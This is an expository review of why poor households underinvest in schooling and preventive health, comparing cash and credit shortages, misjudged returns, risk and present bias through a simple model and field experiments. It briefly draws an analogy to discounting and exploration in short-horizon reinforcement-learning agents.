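# Credit constraints, missing information and risk as explanations of underinvestment, in people and in short-horizon AI

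## Four reasons for passing up a good investment

Underinvestment means forgoing an investment whose true benefits to the decision maker, valued over the long run, exceed its costs. Economists use the word for people as well as firms. A family may be underinvesting if it takes a daughter out of school a year before her final exams, or sleeps without a mosquito net in a malarial district. Either choice saves a little now and probably loses much more later. Development and labor economists disagree about why people do this. One explanation is present bias, an extra weight on the present that makes people abandon earlier plans. The rival explanations are that people cannot raise the money in time, misjudge the returns, or cannot bear the risk.

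Under this definition, the benefits must reach the decision maker. A child who takes deworming pills also stops infecting the neighbors, but a parent who ignores the neighbors' gain is not underinvesting in this sense, even if the village ends up with too little deworming. (Kremer and Glennerster (2011), in *Improving Health in Developing Countries*, count such spillovers among the reasons for low use of prevention, along with shortage of cash and present bias.) The benefits must also be the true ones, valued over the long run, so whether the investment is good doesn't depend on the person's beliefs or her mood on the day the fee is due. A refusal can therefore be sensible and still count as underinvestment. Somebody with no cash and no lender is right to buy food first, even if that means passing up a good investment.

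### Why low schooling and low use of prevention look like cases

Bed nets are the clearest example. In 2007, prenatal clinics in Kenya offered pregnant women insecticide-treated nets, which cost $7 to supply, at a price researchers had randomly assigned to each clinic. Dupas and Miguel (2016) report in *Impacts and Determinants of Health Levels in Low-Income Countries* that 99% of the women took a free net, 92% took one at 15 cents, 72% at 30 cents and 39% at 60 cents. Women who had paid more were no more likely to hang up the net, so higher prices did not simply deter women who had no use for one. *Keeping the Doctor Away*, a set of pricing experiments in Kenya, Guatemala, India and Uganda, found that demand for preventive products was just as sensitive to price.

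These households pass up prevention but pay for treatment, which makes it hard to believe that they don't care much about health. *Behavioral development economics* (Kremer, Rao and Schilbach) cites surveys in which health takes about 10% of household spending in an Indian slum and 8% in rural Kenya. It also describes a Kenyan trial in which raising the price of malaria treatment for young children from $0.30 to $1.50 did not change the share of households buying it.

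Deworming is the most quoted case and the most disputed. In western Kenya in 2001, a program that had dewormed schoolchildren for free began to charge parents at 25 of its 50 schools. Only 18% of children at those schools got the pills, compared with 75% where the pills stayed free. Kremer and Miguel, who ran that trial, have since co-written separate surveys that interpret it differently. Kremer and colleagues compare the fee of about $1 with an estimated private gain of $142 and see a clear failure to invest. Dupas and Miguel are more cautious. Much of the benefit goes to other families and the pills have side effects, so the private return may even have been negative, in which case the parents who refused were not underinvesting. Parents also had to pay before treatment day, which takes some trust.

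Two more cautions apply to the health evidence. First, use is not always low. In Dupas and Miguel's comparison of pricing experiments, more than 65% of people bought at 50 cents in 9 of the 13 combinations of country and product that included that price. Second, some apparent reluctance comes from bad supply. In the Indian district of Udaipur, where vaccination was free, only 2% of one-year-olds had the full basic course, but spot checks also found 45% of health staff absent on a given day, so parents could walk to a clinic and find it shut. Reliable vaccination camps raised full coverage from 6% to about 18%, and camps that also gave parents lentils and a set of plates raised it to 39%.

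Schooling, like prevention, has early costs and late returns. Families pay for fees and uniforms and lose wages at the start, while the higher earnings arrive over a working life. Even small costs can keep children away. *Overcoming behavioral obstacles to escaping poverty* (Bryan, Mazar and colleagues, 2017) describes a Kenyan program that gave pupils free uniforms, at $6 each, and raised attendance by 6.4 percentage points. In Ghana, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer awarded scholarships at random among pupils who had won places at senior high school but struggled to pay. Among boys, 75% of the winners finished, compared with 47% of the others; among girls, 65% did, compared with 36%. So money, or something that money can offset, was keeping qualified pupils out. Completion rates can't show whether the extra years of school repaid these pupils, though, and Kremer and colleagues put education, with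 land, among the investments with relatively low returns. Arguing that people underinvest in schooling therefore takes more assumptions than arguing that they underinvest in bed nets.

### The same refusal, four causes

A researcher who sees a woman decline a net at 60 cents can't tell from the refusal alone which of four reasons explains it. She may have a liquidity constraint, meaning too little cash from savings or borrowing when she has to pay. A credit constraint is the narrower problem of being unable to borrow against future income at a reasonable rate. Her perceived returns, meaning what she believes the net will yield, may be lower than the returns researchers measure. She may face uninsured risk, a chance of loss that she must bear alone because no insurance or help is available. Or she may be putting off the purchase, fully intending to buy a net next week. *Health Behavior in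 Developing Countries* (Dupas, 2011) reviews much the same explanations, but leaves out risk and adds the influence of peers.

A small model shows where each one enters. Let a person live for two periods, with income *y₀* now and *y₁* later. An investment costs *k* now and pays *b* later. Unless someone lends to her, she spends what she has in each period. Satisfaction from spending an amount *c* is its natural logarithm, ln *c*, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount, and losing 20 hurts far more out of 40 than out of 100. She maximizes

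U = ln *c₀* + βδ E[ln *c₁*],

where E is the average over the outcomes she thinks possible. The discount factor δ is the weight on a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. The second weight, β, captures present bias. With more than two periods its role is easier to see:

U = ln *c₀* + β(δ ln *c₁* + δ² ln *c₂* + δ³ ln *c₃* + …).

Each further period of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by δ again, but β applies only once, to everything after the present. A person with β = 1 discounts at a constant rate, while a β below 1 lowers the value of the whole future relative to the present without changing how the person compares two future dates. Kremer and colleagues, who take the formula from the economist David Laibson, put typical estimates of β between 0.7 and 0.9, though β varies widely between individuals.

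(Notation varies, annoyingly. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo (2012), whose review of borrowing constraints and education starts from a similar two-period model, write β for ordinary discounting. Their β is the δ used here.)

She invests when the discounted gain exceeds the pain of paying:

βδ { E[ln(*y₁* + *b*)] − ln *y₁* } > ln *y₀* − ln(*y₀* − *k*).

A shortage of cash acts through *y₀* on the right, because the same fee reduces satisfaction more when a person has less income now and cannot borrow. Wrong beliefs act through *b*, since the person decides on the payoff she expects, which differs from the actual one. Risk acts through the averaging. Because the logarithm flattens out, a payoff that is sometimes large and usually nothing raises average satisfaction by less than a guaranteed payoff with the same mean. Present bias acts through β.

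Beliefs, risk and present bias all shrink the left-hand side, and a single decision shows only which side was larger. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general version of this problem. They show that a reward that grows more slowly, for instance because the person is averse to its risk, produces the same choices as a higher discount rate, so a cautious person can look impatient.

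### A worked example

Set δ = 1, so that steady impatience plays no part. Income is 100 now and 100 later. Schooling costs 20 and pays 30, a return of 50%. For a patient, informed person the pain of paying is ln 100 − ln 80 = 0.223 and the gain is ln 130 − ln 100 = 0.262, so she enrolls. Change one number at a time and she refuses:

| Person | What differs | Satisfaction if she enrolls | If she does not | Choice |
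|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and informed | nothing | ln 80 + ln 130 = 9.250 | ln 100 + ln 100 = 9.210 | enrolls |
| Cash-poor | income now is 40, no borrowing | ln 20 + ln 130 = 7.863 | ln 40 + ln 100 = 8.294 | refuses |
| Misinformed | she thinks schooling pays 22 | ln 80 + ln 122 = 9.186 | 9.210 | refuses |
| Exposed to risk | it pays 90 with probability ⅓, otherwise 0 | ln 80 + ⅓ ln 190 + ⅔ ln 100 = 9.201 | 9.210 | refuses |
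| Present-biased | β = 0.7 | ln 80 + 0.7 ln 130 = 7.789 | ln 100 + 0.7 ln 100 = 7.829 | refuses |

The cash-poor person has sound beliefs and enough patience, and she enrolls if she can borrow freely at zero interest. She borrows 55, pays the fee, and spends 75 in each period, for a total of 8.635. With the same credit but no school, she could spend at most 70 in each period, for a total of 8.497. She also enrolls if a lender pays the 20 directly to the school, because her total is then 8.389, compared with 8.294 if she skips school and doesn't borrow. If she can spend the loan as she likes, she enrolls only with a credit line of more than 28. With a smaller one, she is better off borrowing for food and skipping school, and an observer might wrongly conclude that a lack of credit had never kept her from enrolling.

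The misinformed person still expects to profit, getting 22 back on 20. But on these incomes, the payoff has to exceed 25 to make up for a year with less to spend, so she doesn't invest. Underestimating the payoff by 8 is enough to change her decision.

The person exposed to risk faces an average payoff of 30, the same amount the informed person gets. With 100 to fall back on, she values the gamble as much as a certain payoff of 23.9. This is just under the 25 she needs, so she too makes no mistake in passing up the investment.

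The present-biased person refuses to enroll today, but she would have agreed if asked one period earlier. At that point both periods lie in the future, so β multiplies both and drops out of the comparison. Since 0.7 × 9.250 is more than 0.7 × 9.210, she agrees to enroll, then changes her mind when the fee falls due. This reversal distinguishes present bias from steady impatience. A steadily impatient person with δ = 0.7 and β = 1 would refuse at both times, and by her own long-run valuation she is not underinvesting.

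In this example, a person with any β below 0.85 turns down the investment, and 0.85 is within the range of estimates. This is only weak evidence for present bias, because the model treats a whole period of schooling as "now", while Kremer and colleagues note that the bias probably operates over hours or days. Such a bias could more plausibly stop someone from going to the clinic than from completing three years of secondary school.

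### What would tell them apart

Many of the experiments vary the price, but a price cut can't distinguish between the four reasons. If the fee in the example falls from 20 to 9, all four people enroll. To learn why people refuse, a researcher has to keep the fee fixed and change something else.

The table gives the predicted response to five of these. The predictions assume that the person believes the facts she hears, that the loan is interest-free and goes straight to the school, that the grant is cash in hand on the day, and that the insurance replaces an uncertain payoff with its average and costs nothing up front. They also assume that the commitment device, which lets people restrict or penalize their own later choices to keep to a plan, is offered one period early.

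| Why she refuses | Facts about returns | Loan | Cash grant | Insurance | Commitment device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little cash | no effect | **enrolls** | **enrolls**, if the grant is large enough | no effect | no effect |
| Return underestimated | **enrolls** | enrolls only if she thinks the payoff covers the repayment | may enroll if she was close to doing so | no effect | no effect |
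| Risk | no effect, if she already knows the odds | uncertain: she owes the money even if schooling fails | **enrolls**, if the cushion is large enough | **enrolls** | no effect |
| Present bias | no effect | likely to enroll, since the cost moves out of the present | may enroll if she was close to doing so | no effect | **enrolls**, if she accepts the device |

Facts, insurance and commitment devices are the best interventions for telling the four reasons apart, because each is meant to change the behavior of people held back by only one of them. The cheapest to run is an information experiment, which gives randomly chosen people facts about returns or risks and changes nothing else. The standard example is the economist Robert Jensen's experiment with schoolboys in the Dominican Republic. None of the three interventions isolates one reason perfectly. Facts about an average can also reduce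 a person's uncertainty about how much outcomes vary, and so work partly through risk. Demand for insurance with an upfront premium depends partly on whether people are short of cash or present-biased. Commitment devices attract only people who foresee their own change of mind (called "sophisticated" in the literature, as opposed to "naive"), so low demand for a device is weak evidence against present bias.

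Offering a loan reveals much less about why someone refused an investment than it seems to. With the numbers above, all four refusers accept an interest-free loan for the fee, because each of them either gave too much weight to paying now or could not do so, and the loan lets them pay later. If schooling instead paid 300 with probability one in ten, the average payoff would be the same, but the person exposed to risk would refuse even the loan, because nine times out of ten she would owe 20 and gain nothing from schooling.

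Present bias can also cause a shortage of cash. Kremer and colleagues argue that a patient household without access to credit would build up savings for when it needed them, whereas a present-biased household saves little and runs short. Its liquidity constraint is real, and a loan would relieve it, but the constraint results from present bias (β < 1). Someone who measured only cash on hand would group this household with those that are simply short of cash.

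The cash grant is the most ambiguous of the five, though it is a natural test of whether people lack money. A grant eases the shortage because the fee now comes out of a larger sum. It also eases the fear of risk because a person with savings can more easily withstand a bad outcome. With 150 instead of 100, the gamble that was worth a certain 23.9 becomes worth 25.4. So when enrollment rises after a grant, either a shortage of money or fear of risk could explain why people had not enrolled before.

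The example suggests that the problem is worse than that, because a modest grant could raise enrollment among everyone except the people whose problem is cash. A grant of 20 makes the fee easier to bear for anybody, and it is enough to enroll the misinformed person, the present-biased person (barely) and the person exposed to risk. The cash-poor person refuses until the grant reaches about 47. Grants can also convey information. Dupas and Miguel mention a Moroccan program that labeled its payments to parents as being for education, and the label raised how much parents thought schooling was worth.

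A person was held back by a shortage of cash if she enrolls when offered a loan but would not have enrolled if offered facts, insurance or an early chance to commit instead. Very few trials offer enough of these options to the same population to check.

The same question arises for artificial agents, because designers often give them a short horizon on purpose. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that agents that learn from rewards have a discount factor, γ, that gives each future step less weight than the one before. An agent with a low γ may neglect exploration, which is trying an option for what it reveals rather than for its immediate payoff. But an agent that underrates what it would learn, has too few steps left to try, or lacks the resources to absorb a failed attempt would neglect it too.

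## The view that people cannot raise the money in time

Of the four explanations, a shortage of cash requires the fewest assumptions about the person. She can know what schooling returns, be unafraid of the risk and follow through on every plan, and still be unable to pay a fee due in January with money she will earn ten years later. But the explanation also needs a reason why nobody lends her the money. If schooling returns 50%, a lender could charge 10% and both would come out ahead.

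### Why lenders hold back

A lender can repossess a house if the borrower stops paying, but it can't repossess an education, and a student generally can't pledge her future labor instead. Black, Denning and colleagues (2023), in *Taking It to the Limit*, trace the idea to Milton Friedman, who argued in 1955 that private lenders supply too little credit for acquiring skills because skills can't serve as collateral. Two children with equal prospects will then get unequal schooling if only one has parents who can pay.

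The worked example above treated schooling as all or nothing. Suppose instead that a family with resources *w* chooses how much to spend on it, *h*, and that the child later earns 20√*h*, so each extra unit of schooling adds less than the one before. Satisfaction is again logarithmic, with no discounting and no interest. A family that can borrow freely keeps spending until the last unit of schooling brings back exactly one unit, which happens at *h* = 100 however rich or poor the family is. A family that can't borrow at all maximizes

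ln(*w* − *h*) + ln(20√*h*),

which gives *h* = *w*/3 for any family with less than 300.

| Family's resources | Spending on schooling without credit | Child's later earnings | What one more unit would bring back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 89 | 2.24 |
| 150 | 50 | 141 | 1.41 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |

The family with 150 could pay for the full 100 of schooling but buys only half, because buying all of it would leave 50 to live on while the child studies. Lochner and Monge-Naranjo also point out in their 2012 review that a family can have enough to cover tuition and still be constrained. The poorest family forgoes the most, since its next unit of schooling would more than double its money. With free credit it would borrow 120, using 100 for schooling and 20 for living costs.

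In the example, the poorest family still spends 20 even if the child's talent doubles, so that she earns 40√*h*. A gifted child gains more from each unit of schooling, but she will also be richer later, which makes the family keener to spend on other things now. With logarithmic satisfaction, the two effects cancel out. Real families behave differently. *The Nature of Credit Constraints and Human Capital* (Lochner and Monge-Naranjo, 2011) compares American teenagers with high and low test scores, and finds a 47-point gap in college attendance even among those whose families have the least income and wealth. It attributes the gap to credit limits that vary. The US government ties its student loans to spending on education, and private lenders lend more to borrowers with high earning power, who have more to lose by defaulting. So the collateral problem restricts credit more for some students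 than for others, but doesn't remove it altogether.

Schooling could rise with family wealth because students can't borrow, or because parents enjoy having a child at college and richer parents can afford more of what they enjoy. The easy test the table suggests, checking whether schooling rises with wealth, can't separate these explanations. The 2012 review relies more on comparing two kinds of cost. A student who can borrow cares only about the total, so an extra $1,000 of tuition deters her as much as an extra $1,000 of lost wages. If she can't borrow, tuition deters her more, because she must pay it while she is studying and poor, whereas a higher wage would only add to her income if she worked instead, when she would be better off anyway.

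### The argument over American colleges

In *The Evidence on Credit Constraints in Post-secondary Schooling*, Carneiro and Heckman (2002) estimated that at most 8% of Americans face a short-run credit constraint, meaning that they are short of cash when it is time to enroll. They argued that most of the link between family income and college attendance runs through long-term influences on a child's cognitive and other abilities. On this view, a poor child is already less prepared for college by 18, so a loan at that point comes too late to help much.

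Their evidence came from people who reached college age around 1980. Belley and Lochner (2007), in *The Changing Role of Family Income and Ability in Determining Educational Achievement*, compared that cohort with one that reached college age around 2000 and found that family income had become far more important. Among young people in the later cohort with similar test scores and family backgrounds, those from high-income families were 16 percentage points more likely to attend college than those from low-income families, about twice the earlier gap. The gap between the richest and poorest quarters by both income and wealth was nearly 30 points, but the earlier survey has no data on wealth, so it is unknown whether that gap grew. Between the two cohorts, college became more expensive and more rewarding, while federal loan limits stayed flat after inflation. Among undergraduates at four-year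 public universities who depended on their parents, the share borrowing the federal maximum rose from under 4% to 26% in the 1990s.

The two sides are largely describing different generations, and Lochner and Monge-Naranjo accept that income mattered little in the early 1980s. If the gap between rich and poor came from a taste for college, it should have narrowed as college paid better, because extra earnings are worth more to a poor student than to a rich one. It widened instead, as it would if poor students couldn't borrow enough to take advantage of the higher returns. This suggests that borrowing limits mattered but doesn't prove it, since rich students may also have come to care more about the pleasant jobs that degrees lead to.

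Two later studies, both coauthored by the economist Sarena Goodman, point in opposite directions. In *Parental Resources and College Attendance*, Bulman, Fairlie and colleagues (2021) used tax records to follow American children whose parents won a state lottery. They compared large wins with small ones, and wins before the child finished high school with wins that came too late to affect enrollment that year. Wins averaging $50,000 raised enrollment by at most 0.4 percentage points. Across all wins the effect was 0.6 points per $100,000, and it reached 10 points only for wins of $1 million or more. The effect was, if anything, smaller in poorer households. If lack of cash were the obstacle, the first $50,000 should have produced most of the increase, mainly among the poor. Bulman and colleagues conclude that families treat college partly as consumption, and buy more of it when they become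 rich. They add, however, that children in poorer households may not have been ready for college.

Black and colleagues studied students already in college. The federal government raised the undergraduate borrowing limit in 2007 and 2008, and they compared students who had been borrowing up to the limit with those who hadn't, before and after the change. In Texas, students at the limit who had entered four-year colleges borrowed about $1,800 more over four years. These students were less likely to work in their first years and more likely to graduate, and they earned more ten years later. They also defaulted less, despite owing more. Black and colleagues suggest that the lottery had little effect because the money went to the parents, who may not pass it on.

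Both results can be right, because the lottery study mainly counts who starts college, while the loan study follows people who have already started. Money at 18 may have little effect on whether someone enrolls but still determine whether an existing student can afford to stay. The long-run view also involves a credit constraint, since parents of a toddler can't borrow against the toddler's future earnings either. The 2012 review finds signs that borrowing constraints do more harm in early childhood than at college age. Bulman and colleagues found that lottery wins earlier in adolescence had no larger effect than later ones, but adolescence may already be late for that kind of investment.

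### Students on either side of a cutoff in Chile

Two government programs in Chile lent money for tuition to students who had applied in advance, came from the poorest four-fifths of the income distribution and scored at least about 475, close to the mean, on the national admission test. The economist Alex Solis explained on a World Bank blog that scoring just above or just below that line is close to random, because one careless mistake can make the difference. Students just above and just below it should therefore be alike in ability, family and ambition and differ only in access to credit, so comparing them gives what economists call a regression discontinuity design.

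*Credit Access and College Enrollment* (Solis, 2017) reports that access to loans doubled immediate enrollment and raised the probability of ever enrolling by half. Solis's 2013 working paper puts the enrollment gap between students just above and just below the test-score cutoff for loans at nearly 20 percentage points in each of the first three years. Together, these figures imply that only about one in five students just below the cutoff went straight to college. The smaller effect on ever enrolling suggests that the credit constraint only delayed some of the others, who enrolled later after retaking the test or finding the money elsewhere.

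The most telling result is that loans practically eliminated the enrollment gap between richer and poorer students. If the poorer students had stayed away because they were less prepared for college or less interested in it, some of the gap should have remained, since a loan would not have changed those differences. This makes it hard to believe that family background explains nearly all of the gap, at least among students with average scores who had already asked for a loan.

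Higher enrollment among borrowers is easier to reconcile with present bias, since a loan also moves the cost out of the present. Higher enrollment doesn't prove that the investment was good, either. Some borrowers used the loan to enter universities where fewer students graduate, when they would otherwise have gone to well-regarded vocational institutes.

### Scholarships in Ghana, fifteen years on

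The scholarship trial in Ghana comes closer to ruling out some of the rival explanations. When it began, a year at a public senior high school cost about 20% of the country's GDP per person. In *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories* (2024), Duflo, Dupas and Kremer studied 2,064 teenagers who had won a place but hadn't enrolled by October 2008. Of these, 95% gave money as the main reason. The researchers picked 682 of them at random and paid their whole school bill for four years, about $480 for each student who finished.

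Three-quarters of the scholarship winners enrolled at once, almost four times the rate among the others. In 2017, the gap in completion rates between the two groups was 28 percentage points. The scholarship added an average of 1.26 years of schooling.

A scholarship lowers the price of school, which can bring in people with any of the four problems. This trial is more informative because the students answered a survey beforehand. They expected senior high school to raise their earnings by 276% on average, and about 70% thought it would get them a government job by the age of 25, so low perceived returns can't explain why they stayed out. The Dominican boys in Jensen's experiment did underestimate the returns, but giving them the facts had the least effect on those from the poorest families. Present bias doesn't fit well either, because many students without scholarships kept trying and eventually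 finished. Their families seem to have been collecting the fees bit by bit, and in Ghana the money often comes from aunts, uncles and other relatives. Once the scholarship covered the fees, families who enrolled a child because of it were willing to bear the lost earnings and the cost of materials, which together came to more than half of what the scholarship was worth.

Money was the obstacle for these teenagers, but it is less clear that they were missing a good investment. The latest follow-up, from 2023, found that women who had won scholarships earned 30% more than women who hadn't, and were twice as likely to have a government job. Men had no significant gain in earnings at any point in the fifteen years. The estimates for men are imprecise, and about a fifth of the sample could not be reached for the 2023 follow-up, so a decent return remains possible. Taken at face value, though,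 the results mean that a lack of money kept these men out of an investment that had not paid off by the time they were 32. A binding credit constraint does not by itself show underinvestment, and the trial shows clear signs of both only for women.

The difference seems to come from what happened after school. Roughly half of the women who finished because of the scholarship went on to a university or training college, compared with 5% of the corresponding men. Duflo and colleagues offer an explanation that itself depends on credit. A family that can afford fees for only one child may choose a son with modest chances over a more talented daughter, because women are less likely to stay in paid work. The girls who miss out are then more promising than the boys who miss out. A companion paper, *Intergenerational Impacts of Secondary Education* (Duflo, Dupas and colleagues, 2024), reports better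 survival and cognitive scores among the children of women who had won scholarships, but no such benefit for the children of the men.

Fujimoto and colleagues read the trial differently. They built a model of the Ghanaian economy around its results and estimated that few households are credit-constrained, so that most students who don't enroll have chosen not to. Duflo and colleagues object that the model predicts a 25% smaller effect on completion than the one they measured.

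### Nets on credit and a safe place for cash

Collateral matters much less when the item costs 60 cents, but lack of cash could still produce the sharp fall in demand that Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found in the Kenyan bed-net experiment described earlier. In the logarithmic model, paying 60 cents out of a dollar reduces satisfaction about seven times as much as paying it out of five dollars, so a woman carrying very little money that day has good reason not to buy a net.

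But wrong beliefs, fear of risk or present bias could also produce this drop in demand. The demand curve shows only that about half the women, on that day and with the money they had, would pay at most somewhere between 15 and 60 cents for a net. Making the net free removes the shortage of cash as an obstacle, along with every other reason to hesitate over paying.

Selling nets on credit lets people pay later without lowering the price. In rural Orissa, in eastern India, Alessandro Tarozzi and coauthors worked with a microlender that offered nets at an unsubsidized price, to be repaid in installments. Many households bought them, at prices well above the one that had deterred most of the Kenyan women. This supports the idea that people wanted nets but couldn't raise the whole sum at once. However, the study mainly compared these villages with villages that got free nets and villages that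 got nothing, so it doesn't show how many households would have paid the same price in cash. As in Chile, a loan would also appeal to a present-biased buyer.

People can also raise a lump sum by saving. Dupas and Robinson (2013), in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, tested several simple ways of saving for health in Kenya. Just giving people a safe place to keep money raised their health savings by 66%. Evidently these people wanted to save and could save somewhat more than they had been, so part of their apparent inability to pay for health products came from lacking a safe place to keep money.

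Earmarking money for health, which makes it harder to spend on anything else, helped only people who were saving for emergencies or whose friends and relatives often asked them for money. If temptation had been the main difficulty, earmarking would probably have helped more widely. Requests from friends and relatives, by contrast, make cash hard to save however disciplined its owner is. Group schemes that combined saving with credit had very large effects, but these are harder to interpret because the schemes also added pressure from neighbors.

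### Why not save up?

The Kenyan result raises a question about this explanation, because a family without credit should save until it can afford an investment that pays so well. In *Behavioral Foundations of Microcredit*, which deals with small loans to the poor, Bauer, Chytilová and Morduch (2012) ask why households with such high returns available don't save their way out of their credit constraints.

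Saving works for small purchases that can wait, but many of the costs that matter most are large and must be paid by a certain date. It is puzzling when people don't save up for a bed net, because someone who puts aside five cents a week has 60 cents after three months. But a full course of senior high school in Ghana, including materials and exams, cost about 70% of GDP per person. A family that could save 5% of GDP per person each year would need four years to cover one year's tuition and fourteen to cover the whole course, by which time the child would have grown up. Even a short wait makes students less likely to return to school. Among Ghanaian girls who won scholarships, 72% of those fresh from junior high took up the offer, compared with 56% of those who had been out of school for a year and a half.

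For smaller sums, the lack of a safe place to save is part of the explanation in India as well as in Kenya. Some of the villagers whom Bauer and colleagues studied had given up on local savings clubs because the organizers sometimes ran off with the money. The post office took deposits, but it was in town, too far away for villagers to make small deposits often.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that present bias is also part of the answer. They offered 573 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka choices such as 250 rupees tomorrow or 265 in three months, and raised the later sum step by step to 375. About a third of the villagers made choices consistent with present bias. Among women who borrowed, those with present bias were especially likely to borrow from microcredit groups rather than from other lenders. These groups require small, regular repayments in front of the other members, which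 may give a woman the discipline she lacks when saving alone. The writer Stuart Rutherford calls this "saving down", in which a person gets the lump sum first and makes the deposits afterwards, paying interest.

The pattern holds only for women, and it is a correlation. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that an unseen loss of income could have affected both the choices and the borrowing, since someone short of money this week will also prefer the 250 rupees. They also found that more patient people borrowed more, as one would expect if loans mostly pay for investments. Present bias may well explain why some households never build up savings, but it is a poor explanation for the unpaid fees in Ghana, because even a perfectly disciplined family with that income couldn't have saved the money in time.

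### Why small loans had small effects

The other objection comes from trials of microcredit. Researchers tested access to small loans in randomized trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco, and the six studies, published together in 2015, reported modest benefits on average. If a lack of credit were holding back large numbers of profitable investments, new lenders ought to have set off a visible boom.

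Some of the shortfall arises because most households in a district don't borrow when a lender opens there. If one in five households takes a loan because of the new branch and their income rises by 10%, average income in the district rises by 2%, which a survey can easily miss. The gain is smaller still for households that could already borrow from a moneylender or a relative. The Chilean and Ghanaian studies found large effects partly because they covered only people who had a particular investment in mind and had asked for a loan or said they lacked the money.

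The loans are also a bad match for investments that pay late. Bauer and colleagues point out that microcredit borrowers typically start repaying in weekly installments at once, well before an investment can earn anything, so the first payments have to come out of wages or other income. A one-year loan taken at the start of a four-year course would have to be fully repaid three years before the course ended. Such a loan could help a shopkeeper buy stock that she sells within the week, but it would postpone a shortage of money for school fees by only a few months.

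The trials are evidence against the broad claim that poor households everywhere have highly profitable projects they could pursue if they had a loan. They are much weaker evidence about schooling, because its cost comes in one large sum, its return takes a decade, and hardly any microlender offers a loan that long.

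## The view that people misjudge the returns

A loan for schooling helps only people who already believe that schooling will raise their earnings. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1993 that families act on the returns they perceive, while economists calculate returns from earnings data and tend to assume that families know them. He titled his essay *Adolescent Econometricians* because a teenager deciding whether to stay in school faces the same problem as a professional econometrician. Both have to estimate how much schooling adds to pay when people who stay in school differ in many other ways from those who leave. Professionals with large data sets still disagree, so a fourteen-year-old who knows a few dozen working adults could easily be far off.

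Someone who underestimates the returns to schooling will leave school even if she has the money, the patience and the tolerance for risk to stay. If this is why she leaves, an experiment that tells her the actual returns should be enough to change her decision.

### What Dominican boys believed

In the Dominican Republic around 2000, 80 to 90% of young people finished primary school but only 25 to 30% finished secondary school. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Jensen investigated whether wrong beliefs about the returns to schooling were part of the reason. Nobody had published an estimate of those returns, so he first surveyed 1,500 households in thirty towns. Men aged 30 to 40 who had stopped after secondary school earned an average of 4,479 pesos (RD$) a month, when a peso was worth about six US cents. That was 41% more than the RD$3,180 earned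 by men who had stopped after primary school.

In the spring of 2001, interviewers spoke to 2,250 boys, 15 at each of 150 schools. All were in eighth grade, the last compulsory year. (Jensen left out girls because most girls in his focus groups expected never to have a paid job and wouldn't guess what they might earn.) Each boy estimated what he would earn at age 30 to 40 if he left school that year, and what he would earn if he finished secondary school. He then estimated what men of that age across the country earned with each level of schooling. A boy at a bad school, or one who expects employers to discriminate against him, may be right to expect little for himself, but this shouldn't change what he thinks other men earn.

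| Monthly earnings at age 30 to 40, in RD$ | Measured in the survey | Boys' forecast for themselves | Boys' estimate for other men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school only | 3,180 | 3,516 | 3,478 |
| Secondary school only | 4,479 | 3,845 | 3,765 |
| Gain from secondary school | 1,299 | 329 | 287 |

The boys expected secondary school to add RD$329 a month to their pay, about a quarter of the measured gain. They estimated an even smaller gain for other men, so pessimism about their own prospects can't explain the gap. About 42% expected secondary school to add nothing, while 12% expected more than the measured gain.

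A reasonable person could make this mistake. More than 70% of the boys said they learned about earnings mainly from people in their own community. If educated people who do well move away from a poor neighborhood, the educated adults who remain are those who did badly, and a boy there sees little reward for staying in school. A boy in a rich neighborhood would also underestimate the reward, because the less educated people who can afford to live there did unusually well. Jensen found some support for this account but describes his tests of it as limited.

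### Beliefs that look like impatience

With these beliefs, leaving school made sense for almost any boy. If earnings stay flat until 65 and school is free, a boy who leaves at 14 works for 51 years at 3,516 a month, and one who leaves at 18 works for 47 years at 3,845. Multiplying years by monthly pay gives 179,316 for the first boy and 180,715 for the second, so four more years of school raise lifetime earnings by less than 1%, even without discounting. Jensen calculates that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, leaving at once was worth 11% more than staying. Staying was worthwhile only for a boy with a discount rate of 0.5% or less, or a yearly δ of at least 0.995.

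A boy with an ordinary discount rate of 5% and average beliefs about wages would leave school. With the measured wages, the same simplified calculation favors staying for anyone who discounts at less than about 9% a year. An observer who assumed that the boys knew those wages would therefore mistake their leaving for a sign of a higher discount rate or present bias. Economists could call this as-if discounting, meaning behavior that looks impatient but has another cause, which here is a mistake about wages.

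The boys underestimated the return to schooling, but it is less clear how much they lost as a result, because the measured return is uncertain too. Jensen's 41% falls by about five percentage points when he adjusts for other differences between the men, and a method that uses distance to school to isolate the effect of schooling gives a somewhat larger figure. But a World Bank database gives a Dominican return to secondary school of only 20 to 30% for 2000 to 2006. With a return of 25%, the simplified calculation breaks even at a discount rate of about 5%, before any fees. In that case the boys were still too pessimistic, but many of those who left school gave up little.

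### A paragraph read aloud

At a random half of the schools, the interviewer ended by reading out average monthly earnings, which were about 3,200 pesos for men with only primary school and about 4,500 for men who had finished secondary school. The interviewer also gave the difference in pesos and as a percentage, repeated the main figures, took questions, and warned that these were averages, not predictions for any one boy. Jensen randomized whole schools instead of individual boys because classmates talk to each other.

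Interviewers asked about earnings again four to six months later. Among boys who had heard the statement, the perceived gain from secondary school had risen from RD$322 to RD$765. Among the others, it had risen from RD$336 to RD$418. The statement raised perceived returns by about RD$366, which closed a little over a third of the gap between the perceived and measured gains. This was mainly because boys lowered their estimates of what they would earn without secondary school. They raised their estimates of what they would earn with it by much less. That probably made the statement more effective, because the wage a boy gives up now is a large part of the cost of staying in school. Lowering his estimate of that wage makes school seem cheaper as well as more rewarding.

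A few months after the interviews, 59% of the boys who had heard the statement were back in school, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Over four years they completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average, after adjustment for income, age and similar characteristics. Of the boys who had heard the statement, 32% finished secondary school, compared with 30% of the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

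Jensen's abstract gives the effect as 0.20 to 0.35 years, a range later writers often repeat. The lower figure is the average for all boys. The upper figure seems to refer to the less poor half of the sample, though his estimate for them is 0.33 years and none of his main results is 0.35.

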